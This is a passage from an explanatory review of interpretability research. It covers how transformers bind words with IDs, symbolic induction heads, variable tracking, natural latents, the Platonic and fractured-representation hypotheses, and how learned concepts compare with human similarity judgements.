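| Unchanged | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Bangkok | 99% / 100% |
| Countries swapped | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | Paris | 0% / 3% |
| People swapped | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | Paris | 0% / 1% |
| Both swapped | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | Bangkok | 97% / 99% |

Accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. If it had only lost the pairings, it would have been right by chance about half the time.

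The researchers can estimate the difference between two tags, though they can't observe either tag directly. They averaged the vectors for the first country and for the second over 500 samples, so that the particular countries averaged out, then subtracted the first average from the second. In the example, this gives −1 − (+1) = −2. Adding −2 to France's tag and subtracting it from Thailand's swaps the two. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect, and accuracy stayed at 97% or above.

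The second country also comes later in the text, so the difference might encode the word's position. Feng and Steinhardt checked this by changing the position information that the model uses when it attends to the words. Swapping the positions of the two people barely changed the answers. Moving the countries shifted the answers slightly towards whichever country came later, regardless of the pairing.

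Binding by addition works here because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each word, which Yang and colleagues compare to a slot. It failed in the example of the red circle and the blue square because the network summed everything into one vector. If we summed the vectors for Alice, Bob, France and Thailand, each tag would appear once in its person form and once in its country form, so the total would be the same for either pairing.

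Tags estimated from one kind of text also work, to varying degrees, in another. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the original tags and added replacements. Accuracy was 88% with replacements estimated from the same kind of text, 87% with those from texts that list all the people before all the countries, 71% with those from descriptions of coloured shapes and 47% with those from short biographies. Chance is 33%. The replacements worked better in larger models. But the mechanism is not universal, since Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task in which the model binds in another way.

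### Longer lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups of words and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. To tell them apart, they used pairs of texts such as these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

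They patched the vector at the last word of the second text into the first text. If the vector encodes a position ("the second group"), the model should answer "jam". If it encodes the person in the question, Ann, the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the first text. If it encodes a pointer to the answer itself, the model should answer "pie".

The pointer is useful because transformers of this kind pass information only from earlier words to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a person marked with tea. It must first identify the right person. A patched pointer is hard to tell from a patched answer because both produce "pie", but only the pointer fails if its target is missing from the new text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that a separate test confirmed the pointer.

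In a 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the encoded position, which suggests that the model encoded position only roughly. The same pattern appeared in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

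This fits another result from Feng and Steinhardt, who made new tags by mixing existing ones. The model could use the new tags if they were far enough apart, but it confused tags that were close together. A language model's position code becomes less exact when there are many items, unlike a computer's memory addresses, which are as exact for the tenth item as for the first. Experiments with two or three pairs therefore make binding look more exact than it is in longer texts.

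### Three kinds of heads for one rule

A binding ID records which words belong together in one text. Completing "cloud, fork" with "cloud" after seeing "lamp, river, lamp" requires a more general code, one for the role "first word, repeated later" that applies to any words. We can call such a code a *symbol-like variable* if it stays the same whichever word fills the role and the network's output depends on it.

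Yang and colleagues looked for such codes in 13 open models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a rule, either ABA or ABB, and an unfinished third one. The researchers drew the words and word pieces at random, so associations between them were no help. Llama 3.1 70B completed 95% of the prompts correctly. The proposed mechanism has three stages, each carried out by its own attention heads:

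1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the words within an example. At the third word of "lamp, river, lamp", such a head finds the match with the first word. What it passes on is the matching word's place in the example and not the word "lamp", so "cloud, fork, cloud" gives much the same result.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They look at the roles that completed the earlier examples and predict which role comes next, in this case A.
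3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the word that fills role A in the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

The main causal test depends on a careful choice of prompts. Here is a shortened version:

- lamp, river, lamp; cloud, fork, … (ABA, answer "cloud")
- river, lamp, lamp; fork, cloud, … (ABB, answer "cloud")

Both prompts have "lamp" as the third word and "cloud" as the right answer, so patching a code for either word from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. But patching a code for the role "repeat the second word" should make the model favour "fork", which is not the right answer to either prompt. Patching did push the model towards "fork", first in early layers at the third word of each example, then in middle layers at the end of the prompt. A second pair of prompts kept the rule and swapped the last two words, to find where the model represents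 the word itself. Patching between these prompts had its effect in later layers, as the account predicts for retrieval heads.

The heads' attention patterns also fit their proposed functions. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third word to the word it repeats, symbolic induction heads to the third words of the earlier examples, and retrieval heads to the correct word in the unfinished example. Similarity analysis supported the same division, since the outputs of symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were alike mainly when the role was the same, and those of retrieval heads mainly when the word was the same.

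The model also needs these heads. In Llama 3 70B, Yang and colleagues switched off the heads of each kind in order of their causal scores, and the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off nearly all the model's heads to get the same result.

The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from the ordinary *induction heads* researchers already knew of, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Heads' scores on the two measures have a correlation of only 0.13. Symbolic induction scores have a correlation of 0.82 with scores for producing *function vectors*, which encode a task the model has inferred from examples. So the symbolic induction heads aren't an entirely new discovery, but Yang and colleagues offer an explanation of what these heads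 compute.

Yang and colleagues found similar mechanisms for two other tasks, analogies between strings of letters and analogies between words, in every model family except GPT-2, where the results were unclear. The codes are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of heads still contain some information about the particular words. They suggest this could explain why the content of a problem affects how well language models reason about it.

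### Following variables through a program

Programs use variables explicitly. In the program "k = 2, j = k, w = j", finding the value of w takes three steps, from w to j, from j to k, and from k to 2. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on 450,000 programs of this kind. Each program had 16 assignments and a final line with the variable whose value the transformer had to find, which took one to four steps. The other assignments included chains that led to other variables. After training, the transformer gave the correct value for over 99.9% of new programs.

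The network learned in three stages. At first it learned only to answer with a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network began answering with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut helped because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. The network was over 90% accurate when the answer was on line 1. Much later in training, accuracy rose to 99%, regardless of where the answer was or how long the chain was.

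To trace the final method, the researchers ran each program a second time with a different number at the start of the chain, and patched activations from that run into the original. Across successive layers, the network usually moved the number from the right-hand side of one assignment to the right-hand side of the next. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses a general operation rather than learning each step separately.

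Wu and colleagues also found that numbers and variable names occupy separate subspaces, with 10 directions carrying the numbers and 26 carrying the names. Swapping only the number directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time. The network therefore represents numbers and names separately and uses both representations to produce its answer, even though nobody designed it to have variables.

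But when the answer is on line 1, the network still often uses its earlier shortcut, copying the number straight to the end of the program in the first layers without following the chain. A researcher who knew only about the chain-following mechanism would predict the right answer for these programs, but would be wrong about what happens inside the network and which edits would change the answer.

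### What makes these mechanisms appear?

Pretrained models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show why such mechanisms develop. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB task, with one complete example in each prompt. They varied the training data and the networks' design.

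They needed a measure of whether a network has a code for the rule that works with any words. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the example's third word over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts. Both sets used the same words, so the difference between the averages, e_A and e_B, reflects only the rule. To switch the rule on a new ABA prompt, they changed the activations h at that word in every layer:

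h ← h − e_A + e_B

The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the other rule's answer. For example, after "lamp, river, lamp; cloud, fork", it should answer "fork". The test prompts use new combinations of words, so a high flip rate means one fixed change switches the rule whatever the words are.

| What varied | Least diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
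|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of words tied to one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, vocabulary of 100 | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The first row is the least surprising. Networks that saw 200 examples memorised them and failed on new prompts, so they had not learned the rule in any form.

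For the second row, Li and Webb made some words appear only in role A during training and others only in role B. Accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed close to 100% even when every word had a fixed role, but the flip rate collapsed. The networks had apparently learned which words go with which role and did not need the pattern. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that words seen only as A now appeared as B. Networks trained on fixed roles failed this test with a vocabulary of 100 words but passed it with larger vocabularies, however many of the words had fixed roles. Li and Webb also measured the flip rates in this row on reversed prompts, where the learned associations mislead the network.

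The last row changes the length of the patterns as well as the number of rules. The ten rules are patterns of five words, such as ABCBA, and the two are patterns of three. The longer patterns may account for part of the increase.

Next, Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed likely to help with symbols. They gave each position in the sequence its own weights in part of the network, made queries, keys and values identical, and replaced the inner product in attention with a small learned network. The flip rate was 100% for the first two changes and about 90% for the third. They also tested a *multilayer perceptron*, a plain stack of layers that has no attention and receives the whole prompt as one long vector. It reached 100% too, but needed about twice as much training as the transformer.

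The perceptron result is striking, but the test was somewhat easier. A perceptron has no separate vector for the third word, so the researchers had to shift its entire hidden state. The result shows that one fixed change switches the rule for any words, but it doesn't show where the network encodes the rule or how it uses it. Li and Webb say it is an open question how the perceptron implements the mechanism.

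Li and Webb conclude that diverse data, not architecture, is the main cause. This is well supported for the features they removed, but network size also matters. With a vocabulary of 50 words, their standard 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0% when it first solved the task, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A two-layer network had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it solved the task. They suggest that the small network lacks the capacity for the statistical shortcut. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that two layers are enough to learn an abstract pattern. Limited data may therefore delay the development of a variable without preventing it.

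Tests of binding gave similar results. In sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right answer is "tall", Li and Webb replaced the tag for one pair with the tag for the other. The network switched to the other person's attribute in 100% of cases when words had no fixed roles, and in 44% when every word had one. With a vocabulary of only five words, it switched in 23% of cases. A perceptron again did as well as a transformer.

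These small networks reproduce only part of what Yang and colleagues found. They develop symbol abstraction heads, which infer the rule, but they apply it with a rotation rather than with symbolic induction and retrieval heads. At the end of the prompt, the network holds the two words of the unfinished example in separate subspaces, one for role A and one for role B, and the output depends only on the subspace for role B. The later layers rotate the activations to move the word in role A into that subspace if the rule is ABA, and leave the word in role B there if the rule is ABB.

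Probes support this description. Li and Webb trained a probe on prompts with one rule to detect whether a particular word was the right answer, then tested it on prompts with the other rule. Within one rule, the right answer always fills the same role, but the other rule assigns the answer to a different role, so the test shows whether the probe detects the word's role or whether it is the answer. Probes on the first five layers always detected the role, and probes on the last five always detected the answer. The study therefore explains how a code for a role can arise, but not what causes the complete three-stage mechanism in large models, which is still unknown. Li and Webb suspect that the mechanism requires more varied rules.

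### Are these symbols?

Swapping binding IDs while keeping the words the same changes the answer in the way the IDs' meaning predicts. This makes them more like the symbols on Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape than the labels on their network's nodes. The role codes for ABA and ABB also meet the definition of a symbol-like variable fairly well, because they are largely the same whatever the words are and the output depends on them. Smolensky proved that a filler can be recovered from its role, and these experiments show that trained networks do recover it.

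Dependence on training data is a more complicated objection. Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory describes how a mind works, not how it came to work that way, so a symbol that a network learned could still be a symbol. But a Classical machine that can apply a rule to some words is guaranteed to be able to apply it to any others, because the rule never refers to particular words. The data experiments undermine that guarantee for networks. Li and Webb's networks can be almost perfect on ordinary prompts and still fail when familiar words change roles. The flip rate also falls gradually as more words have fixed roles, so a network can have a variable that works in some cases and not in others. Good behaviour on familiar inputs therefore isn't evidence of a symbol, and a researcher has to intervene to find out whether the network has one.

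The tasks are also narrow. They involve repeated words, lists of pairs, short analogies and chains of up to four assignments, and the item filling a role is nearly always a single word, letter or digit. Classical symbols can combine into expressions that fill roles in larger expressions, as "the man who loves Mary" does in "Bill hates the man who loves Mary". None of these experiments tests whether a model can bind a structured expression to a variable and later take it apart.

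Even on these simple tasks, the codes are inexact. Role codes retain traces of particular words, and position codes become less distinct in the middle of a list. People's reasoning also depends on content, as Yang and colleagues point out, so inexact variables may be a poor reason to think models differ from people. But they fit Smolensky's view of symbolic rules as approximations better than they fit the Classical view. For these models, the approximation is very good with two pairs of words and noticeably worse with twenty.

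## Should training be expected to produce orderly concepts that others share?

Li and Webb's networks developed a general code for a rule when their training data were varied, but otherwise they often relied on associations with particular words. Researchers disagree about what to expect from training more generally. Some think the world favours certain concepts, so any good learner will find roughly the same ones. Others think ordinary training tends to produce disorganised representations even when the outputs are correct.

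The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, whose best-known advocate is the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is a version of the optimistic view. According to the hypothesis, a few summary quantities, such as the temperature of a gas, contain nearly everything about a system that helps predict the rest of the world. These summaries would roughly match human concepts, and a wide range of minds and machines should arrive at them.

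### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into mathematics. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Alice wants a guarantee that she can express her latent in terms of Bob's, whatever his happens to be. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has one if her latent meets two conditions:

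- *Mediation*: given the latent, the parts of the system are independent of one another.
- *Redundancy*: an observer can ignore any one part and still estimate the latent equally well.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. One of their examples is the bias of a loaded die rolled 1,000 times, with the rolls split into two halves. Suppose the die shows a six a quarter of the time. Someone who doesn't know this and sees 125 sixes in the first 500 rolls will expect about 125 in the next 500, rather than the 83 expected from a fair die. But someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the second half from the first, so the bias mediates between them. Either half alone also gives an estimate of the bias with a typical error of about 0.02, so the bias is approximately redundant.

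Other variables meet only one of the conditions:

| Variable | Makes the halves independent? | Can be estimated from either half? |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of the first 500 rolls | Yes | No |
| Whether sixes are more common than one in six | No | Yes, unless the rate is very close to one in six |
| The bias of the die | Yes | Yes, approximately |

The record contains too much detail and the yes-or-no variable too little.

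### Why Bob's model must contain Alice's variable

The argument is simplest if each half determines Alice's latent exactly. Let f₁(X₁) be her latent computed from the first half, and f₂(X₂) the same latent computed from the second. Redundancy means the two are always equal.

If a latent M in Bob's model mediates between the halves, then the halves are independent given M, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Since these two quantities are also always equal, they must be constant once M is known. Alice's latent then has only one possible value, so M encodes it, perhaps along with other information. If Bob's latent is also natural, the same argument works in reverse, and each latent encodes the other.

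The guarantee also requires redundancy. Bob could use the full record of the first half as his latent, because it always mediates. Alice can then translate her latent into his terms only if she can estimate it from the first half alone. Bob could also use the second half, so she must be able to estimate her latent from that half alone too.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the result to interpretability. Suppose Bob is a neural network that has learned to predict the rolls. If a researcher finds activations that make the two halves independent, those activations must encode the bias, however messy the rest of the network is. The result holds even if the network has also learned from data that people can't use, because Alice and Bob have to agree only about the observations in question.

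Most real variables meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove error bounds. In one example, Alice and Bob each flip the same coin 1,000 times and note whether heads or tails came up more often. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Their notes usually agree, but may differ if the coin is nearly fair. On average, Bob's flips leave 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's note, which takes one bit to specify. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her note. The bound loosens as the number of parts increases, so Wentworth and Lorell divide the die rolls into two halves instead of treating them as 1,000 separate parts.

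Many systems have no useful natural latent. The heights of a parent and a child are related through shared genes, for example, but neither height is enough to identify those genes. Where natural latents do exist, Wentworth and Lorell expect learners to use them. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which suits a predictor with limited capacity. It is also the largest redundant one, which suits a system that must cope with missing inputs. These arguments are reasonable but informal, and they don't show that any particular training method will find such variables.

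### Do networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the view that a picture and a sentence are two projections of one underlying reality. If the hypothesis is right, models' representations should approach a common representation of that reality as the models grow and improve, whatever their architecture, task or type of data.

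Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images with matching texts. For each pair, they found the k nearest neighbours of the image in a vision model and of the text in a language model, then measured how many neighbours the two lists had in common. The overlap with vision models was greater for stronger language models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this is much weaker evidence than later work has suggested. With more data, agreement falls sharply unless k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, grows in proportion to the dataset. Two models might agree, for example, that a husky's nearest neighbours are other dogs, but disagree about which of a thousand huskies is most similar. They also found that, among recent language models, stronger ones no longer agree more with vision models. They conclude that vision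 and language models share coarse structure, but that there is no evidence they are converging on a single representation.

The choice of images also affects the result. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how closely vision models agree about each image and finds that selecting images by this measure can change how well vision models align with language models.

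### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that good performance doesn't imply a good representation. Their *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* is that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce representations with two faults. A representation is *fractured* if it has separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is *entangled* if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the foliage in the background.

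Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces a picture that shows the network's entire behaviour. Any hidden unit's activations can be displayed as a picture in the same way.

One of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the parents of the next generation, and the software varied the parents' networks, sometimes adding new units. This search is *open-ended*, meaning that nobody sets a target in advance. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull by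 gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The trained network's picture looks identical to the original skull.

The hidden units of the two networks look very different. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and many units show fine patterns that look nothing like a skull.

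Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, one weight changes the height of the mouth, and another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the skull in ways that have no clear meaning. They chose examples that show both networks at their best, and also published the complete set.

A code can look disorganised unit by unit and still have clear directions, as the two-unit layer for colour and shape did. To rule this out, the researchers also changed the weights along random directions. The bred skull still varied in meaningful ways, but the trained one did not.

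Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order of discovery. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, so later changes could build on it. The breeding algorithm seems to matter less, since when earlier researchers used it to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, it produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals.

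### From the skull to large models

The experiment shows convincingly that identical outputs can come from very different representations, but it is weaker evidence about what large models learn. The trained network was shown only one skull, whose mouth never changed, so nothing in its data favored representing the mouth's height separately. The bred network descends from many pictures that people selected, and its controls may make sense to people partly because of that selection.

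Kumar and colleagues raise the first of these problems themselves. They suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn a single representation of symmetry, but it might also become more accurate without becoming better organised. They expect fracture to persist where data are scarce, such as at the frontiers of knowledge.

Their examples from large models are mostly behavioural failures. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but not the words at given positions in a sentence. It could also draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's.

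These few attempts used models that newer ones have replaced, and the failures have other possible explanations. For instance, replacing arbitrary words conflicts with a language model's tendency to write grammatical sentences. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that success is equally hard to interpret. GPT-4 may have developed a single procedure for adding objects, or learned enough separate ones to cover the usual cases.

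Studies of networks' internal workings are better evidence, but their results are mixed. Two findings match what the hypothesis predicts: Othello-GPT learned a collection of local rules, and a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule for numbers of roughly that size. However, the language models that completed ABA and ABB patterns used much the same role codes for arbitrary words, as we would expect if their representation were unified.

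Gradient descent can also produce more orderly representations if training rewards them. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a study that shares two authors with Kumar and colleagues' paper, added a second network that tries to compress the main network's activations. Training then minimises

task error + λ × compression error

where λ sets the strength of the second term. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this favours symmetry and repetition. When Sheppard and colleagues trained a network to draw a Picbreeder butterfly in this way, its hidden units showed much more of the butterfly's symmetry than those of an ordinary trained network.

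They also tried the method on a transformer that had to learn division modulo 97. On this task, networks typically memorise the training examples first and only much later begin to solve new ones, a delay known as *grokking*. The extra term reduced the number of training steps by a factor of about 12 compared with a standard penalty on large weights, not counting the training of the second network. The transformer trained without the extra term also developed highly regular activations after about 79,000 steps, so gradient descent alone can find an orderly solution, at least on a small, fully regular task.

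### How a concept direction forms and fades

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculated exactly how one kind of order develops during training. Their simplest network has two layers and no non-linear functions, and its data consist of squares and circles in red and blue. Its code for shape is orderly if the difference between a square and a circle has the same direction for both colours. They measure this by the cosine

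α = cos(red square − red circle, blue square − blue circle)

where each name stands for the average activations for that kind of object. If α is 1, shape has a perfectly consistent direction. The lower α is, the worse a shape probe trained on red objects does on blue ones.

The code has a part for shape, a part for colour and an *interaction* part, which separates red circles and blue squares from the other two objects. The interaction adds to the shape difference for one colour and subtracts from it for the other. If ν is the strength of the interaction part divided by that of the shape part, then

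α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

The same ratio can be calculated for the network's inputs, νₓ, and for the outputs it is trained to produce, νᵧ. At the end of training, α approaches

(1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

Shape therefore ends up with a perfect direction if either the inputs or the target outputs have no interaction part. Separate labels for shape and colour meet this condition, but next-word prediction may not, because its targets are noisier.

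Suppose the interaction is as strong as shape in the inputs and a quarter as strong in the targets. Then νₓνᵧ is ¼ and α should end at ⅓. If both parts start at a strength of 0.001, the exact solution gives the following values, with time in multiples of how long shape takes to reach a strength of 1:

| Time | Shape | Interaction | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
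| 8.4 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.51 |
| 554 | 100 | 49 | 0.34 |

The shape and interaction parts both grow exponentially at first, with shape growing four times as fast. Each part's growth slows as it becomes strong, so the interaction later catches up. As a result, the direction for shape is almost perfectly consistent early in training and then gradually becomes less so. Smaller starting weights make this peak in consistency higher and longer, so a network whose training ends at the peak can appear to have a permanently consistent direction.

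Non-linear functions weaken the direction further. Yang, Saxe and Latham prove that in very wide two-layer networks, a ReLU never moves α further from zero. With a ReLU, even perfectly clean targets no longer guarantee that α ends at 1.

The theory depends on strong assumptions, including that the output layer is always optimal for the current activations. But small image networks behaved much as it predicts. Their peak α was higher when their starting weights were smaller, and their final α was higher in deeper layers. In another image network, α rose, fell and settled well below 1.

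The researchers also tested Gemma 4, a recent language model, on 18 concepts, each a translation between two languages. Removing the non-linear function just before the layer they measured raised α for all 18 and improved the accuracy of transferred probes by about 1 percentage point on average. This supports the result about non-linear functions, but it doesn't show that concept directions in large models peak and decline, because the test used a model that was already trained. The theory also covers only what Lee and colleagues call the formation of a linear representation, not its use.

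### Objections to natural latents

Critics of Wentworth's earlier work objected that a central theorem held only for infinitely many variables. The world contains finitely many windows, so such a theorem can't explain why different minds would share the concept of a window. The 2025 theorems largely resolve this objection because they give error bounds for finite data, as in the coin example.

It is harder to explain why simple summaries exist at all. We know that a few numbers summarise 500 die rolls because the example was set up that way. Wentworth and Lorell show that two variables have an exact natural latent only if they are independent given some quantity that can be calculated from either one. They also argue informally that temperature is approximately such a quantity for distant parts of a gas. But nobody has derived "window" or "tree" in this way. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*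 accepts that everyday concepts are more complicated and proposes building them from several natural latents. Critics suspect that conditions loose enough to include windows would also admit a great many other variables. A network's architecture, training and goals would then determine which ones it used.

A different objection to both the wider hypothesis and the Platonic one is that current models may agree because they learn from similar data. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they build cameras for the light that human eyes can see. Defenders reply that satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would extend the agreement to other subjects. Critics answer that people also design the instruments that collect this data, and that physics uses different concepts at different scales, which don't always fit together smoothly.

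This objection counts against the claim that every capable mind must share our concepts. It doesn't affect the theorems, because they assume that Alice and Bob already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the observations into parts. Interpretability researchers may not need such a strong claim as long as models learn mainly from human data, but they would have less reason to expect familiar concepts in a model trained on something else.

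### What would tell the two cases apart?

The theorems and the skull experiment are compatible. The theorems specify which information Bob's latent must contain, but not how he encodes it. In the terms used at the start, they guarantee presence but not separability, so a network could encode the die's bias in a fractured and entangled way. The skull experiment also doesn't test the theorems, because a single fixed picture has no uncertain quantity, such as a mouth of unknown height, that an observer could estimate from its parts.

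More accurate outputs can't settle the matter either. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent on ordinary observations and still differ under intervention. A better test would start with a concept that a model uses in many contexts, such as counting. Researchers would find how the model represents a number while it counts bricks, change that representation, and then make the same change while the model counts apples or something rare in its training data. If the representation is unified, the same change should work in every context. If it is fractured, each context will need a different change, and if it is entangled, the changes will have side effects. Li and Webb's flip rate is a test of this kind for a single rule.

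Researchers could test whether networks share the concept by training several separately and learning a translation between their codes from common cases only. If the networks do share it, a change to one network's code should also work in rare cases when translated to another's. If the networks agree only on common cases, the result would fit the coarse similarity that Koepke and colleagues found.

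The skull networks could provide a test that needs fewer resources. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and so on. If single weights begin to control the mouths of all the skulls, varied data can repair fracture. If the pictures remain accurate but changes to single weights still produce meaningless distortions, more data of this kind isn't enough.

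## How closely do learned concepts match human ones?

Koepke and colleagues compared networks with one another. Human *concepts* are the categories and properties that people use to treat different cases alike. To find out whether networks share them, researchers also need data from people. Psychologists have long collected people's judgments about which objects seem similar, which things belong to a category and what rule explains a puzzle.

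### The odd one out

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* describes THINGS, a database of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Much of the data on similarity comes from this database. In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three of the objects and picks the one least like the other two. People have made 4.7 million of these choices. Two objects count as similar if people often pick the third as the odd one out, whatever it is.

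Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, worked backwards from the choices to the properties behind them. They gave each object a list of weights, one for each property, or *dimension*. The similarity s of two objects is the inner product of their weights, and the probability that a person pairs objects i and j, leaving out k, is

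p = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ))

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "green". Someone's weights are (2, 1) for a lizard, (2, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a leaf. The similarity is 4 for lizard and dog, 1 for lizard and leaf, and 0 for dog and leaf, so this person should pair the lizard with the dog 94% of the time. If being green mattered more to them than being an animal, the weights might be (1, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and they would pair the lizard with the leaf 94% of the time.

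The fitting procedure starts with 150 dimensions, none with a preset meaning, and gives each object random weights on them. It then adjusts the weights to predict the choices. Weights can't be negative, so one dimension can't cancel another, and a penalty pushes them towards zero because only a few properties matter for any one object. The procedure deletes dimensions whose weights are near zero for almost all objects, which left 68 dimensions when it was fitted to people's choices.

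The researchers did the same for VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The network doesn't make such choices itself, so they computed them from its activations near the output, pairing the two images whose activations had the largest inner product. They obtained 70 dimensions from 20 million of these choices.

Two raters who didn't know which dimensions came from people judged whether each was mainly semantic (like "food"), mainly visual (like "round"), or a mixture. The human dimensions were mostly semantic. VGG-16 and four other networks had more visual and mixed ones. Mahner and colleagues found a smaller visual bias in CLIP, which learns from captions.

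Representational similarity analysis gave a correlation of 0.55 between people and VGG-16, but it couldn't show where the two differed. Matching individual dimensions revealed some of the differences, though even the best matches, with correlations of up to 0.80, hid others. The human "animal" dimension was high for animals generally, while the network's version was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Heat maps and generated images had seemed to confirm the labels of the network's dimensions, so a researcher who relied on those methods alone would probably have accepted the label "animal".

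Because these choices, like similarity analysis, depend on whatever dominates the activations, they don't show that semantic information is missing. VGG-16 can sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so a good deal of semantic information is evidently available to its last layer.

### Training a network towards human judgements

If the semantic information is present but underweighted, it should be possible to increase its weight. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues learned a single linear transformation of a pretrained vision network's activations, x′ = Wx + b, to match the THINGS choices (*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, 2025). The result agreed with people on 61.7% of test choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing and a limit of about 66.7% set by disagreement among people. Since one linear transformation was enough to get this close, the original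 activations must have contained most of the relevant information.

The transformed network then assigned probabilities to the possible choices for 10 million sets of three photographs, and the researchers trained other networks to reproduce those probabilities. To test the results, they collected new human choices at three levels of abstraction. The table gives the range of accuracy across networks.

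| The three images | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| From within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A network's accuracy can be higher than the rate at which people agree with one another, because the answer counted as correct is the majority's choice, which is easier to predict than an individual's.

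The networks improved most on broad categories, where one image classifier had started barely above chance. Training on labels rewards a classifier for telling a lizard from a leaf, but not for placing the lizard nearer to a dog than to the leaf. In that classifier, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and the extra training moved them towards other animals. Two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision networks had done before the extra training.

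The human structure also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons when the networks had to learn new classes from one labelled example each. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that human judgements contain mistakes and may vary between cultures, so perfect agreement would not always be desirable.

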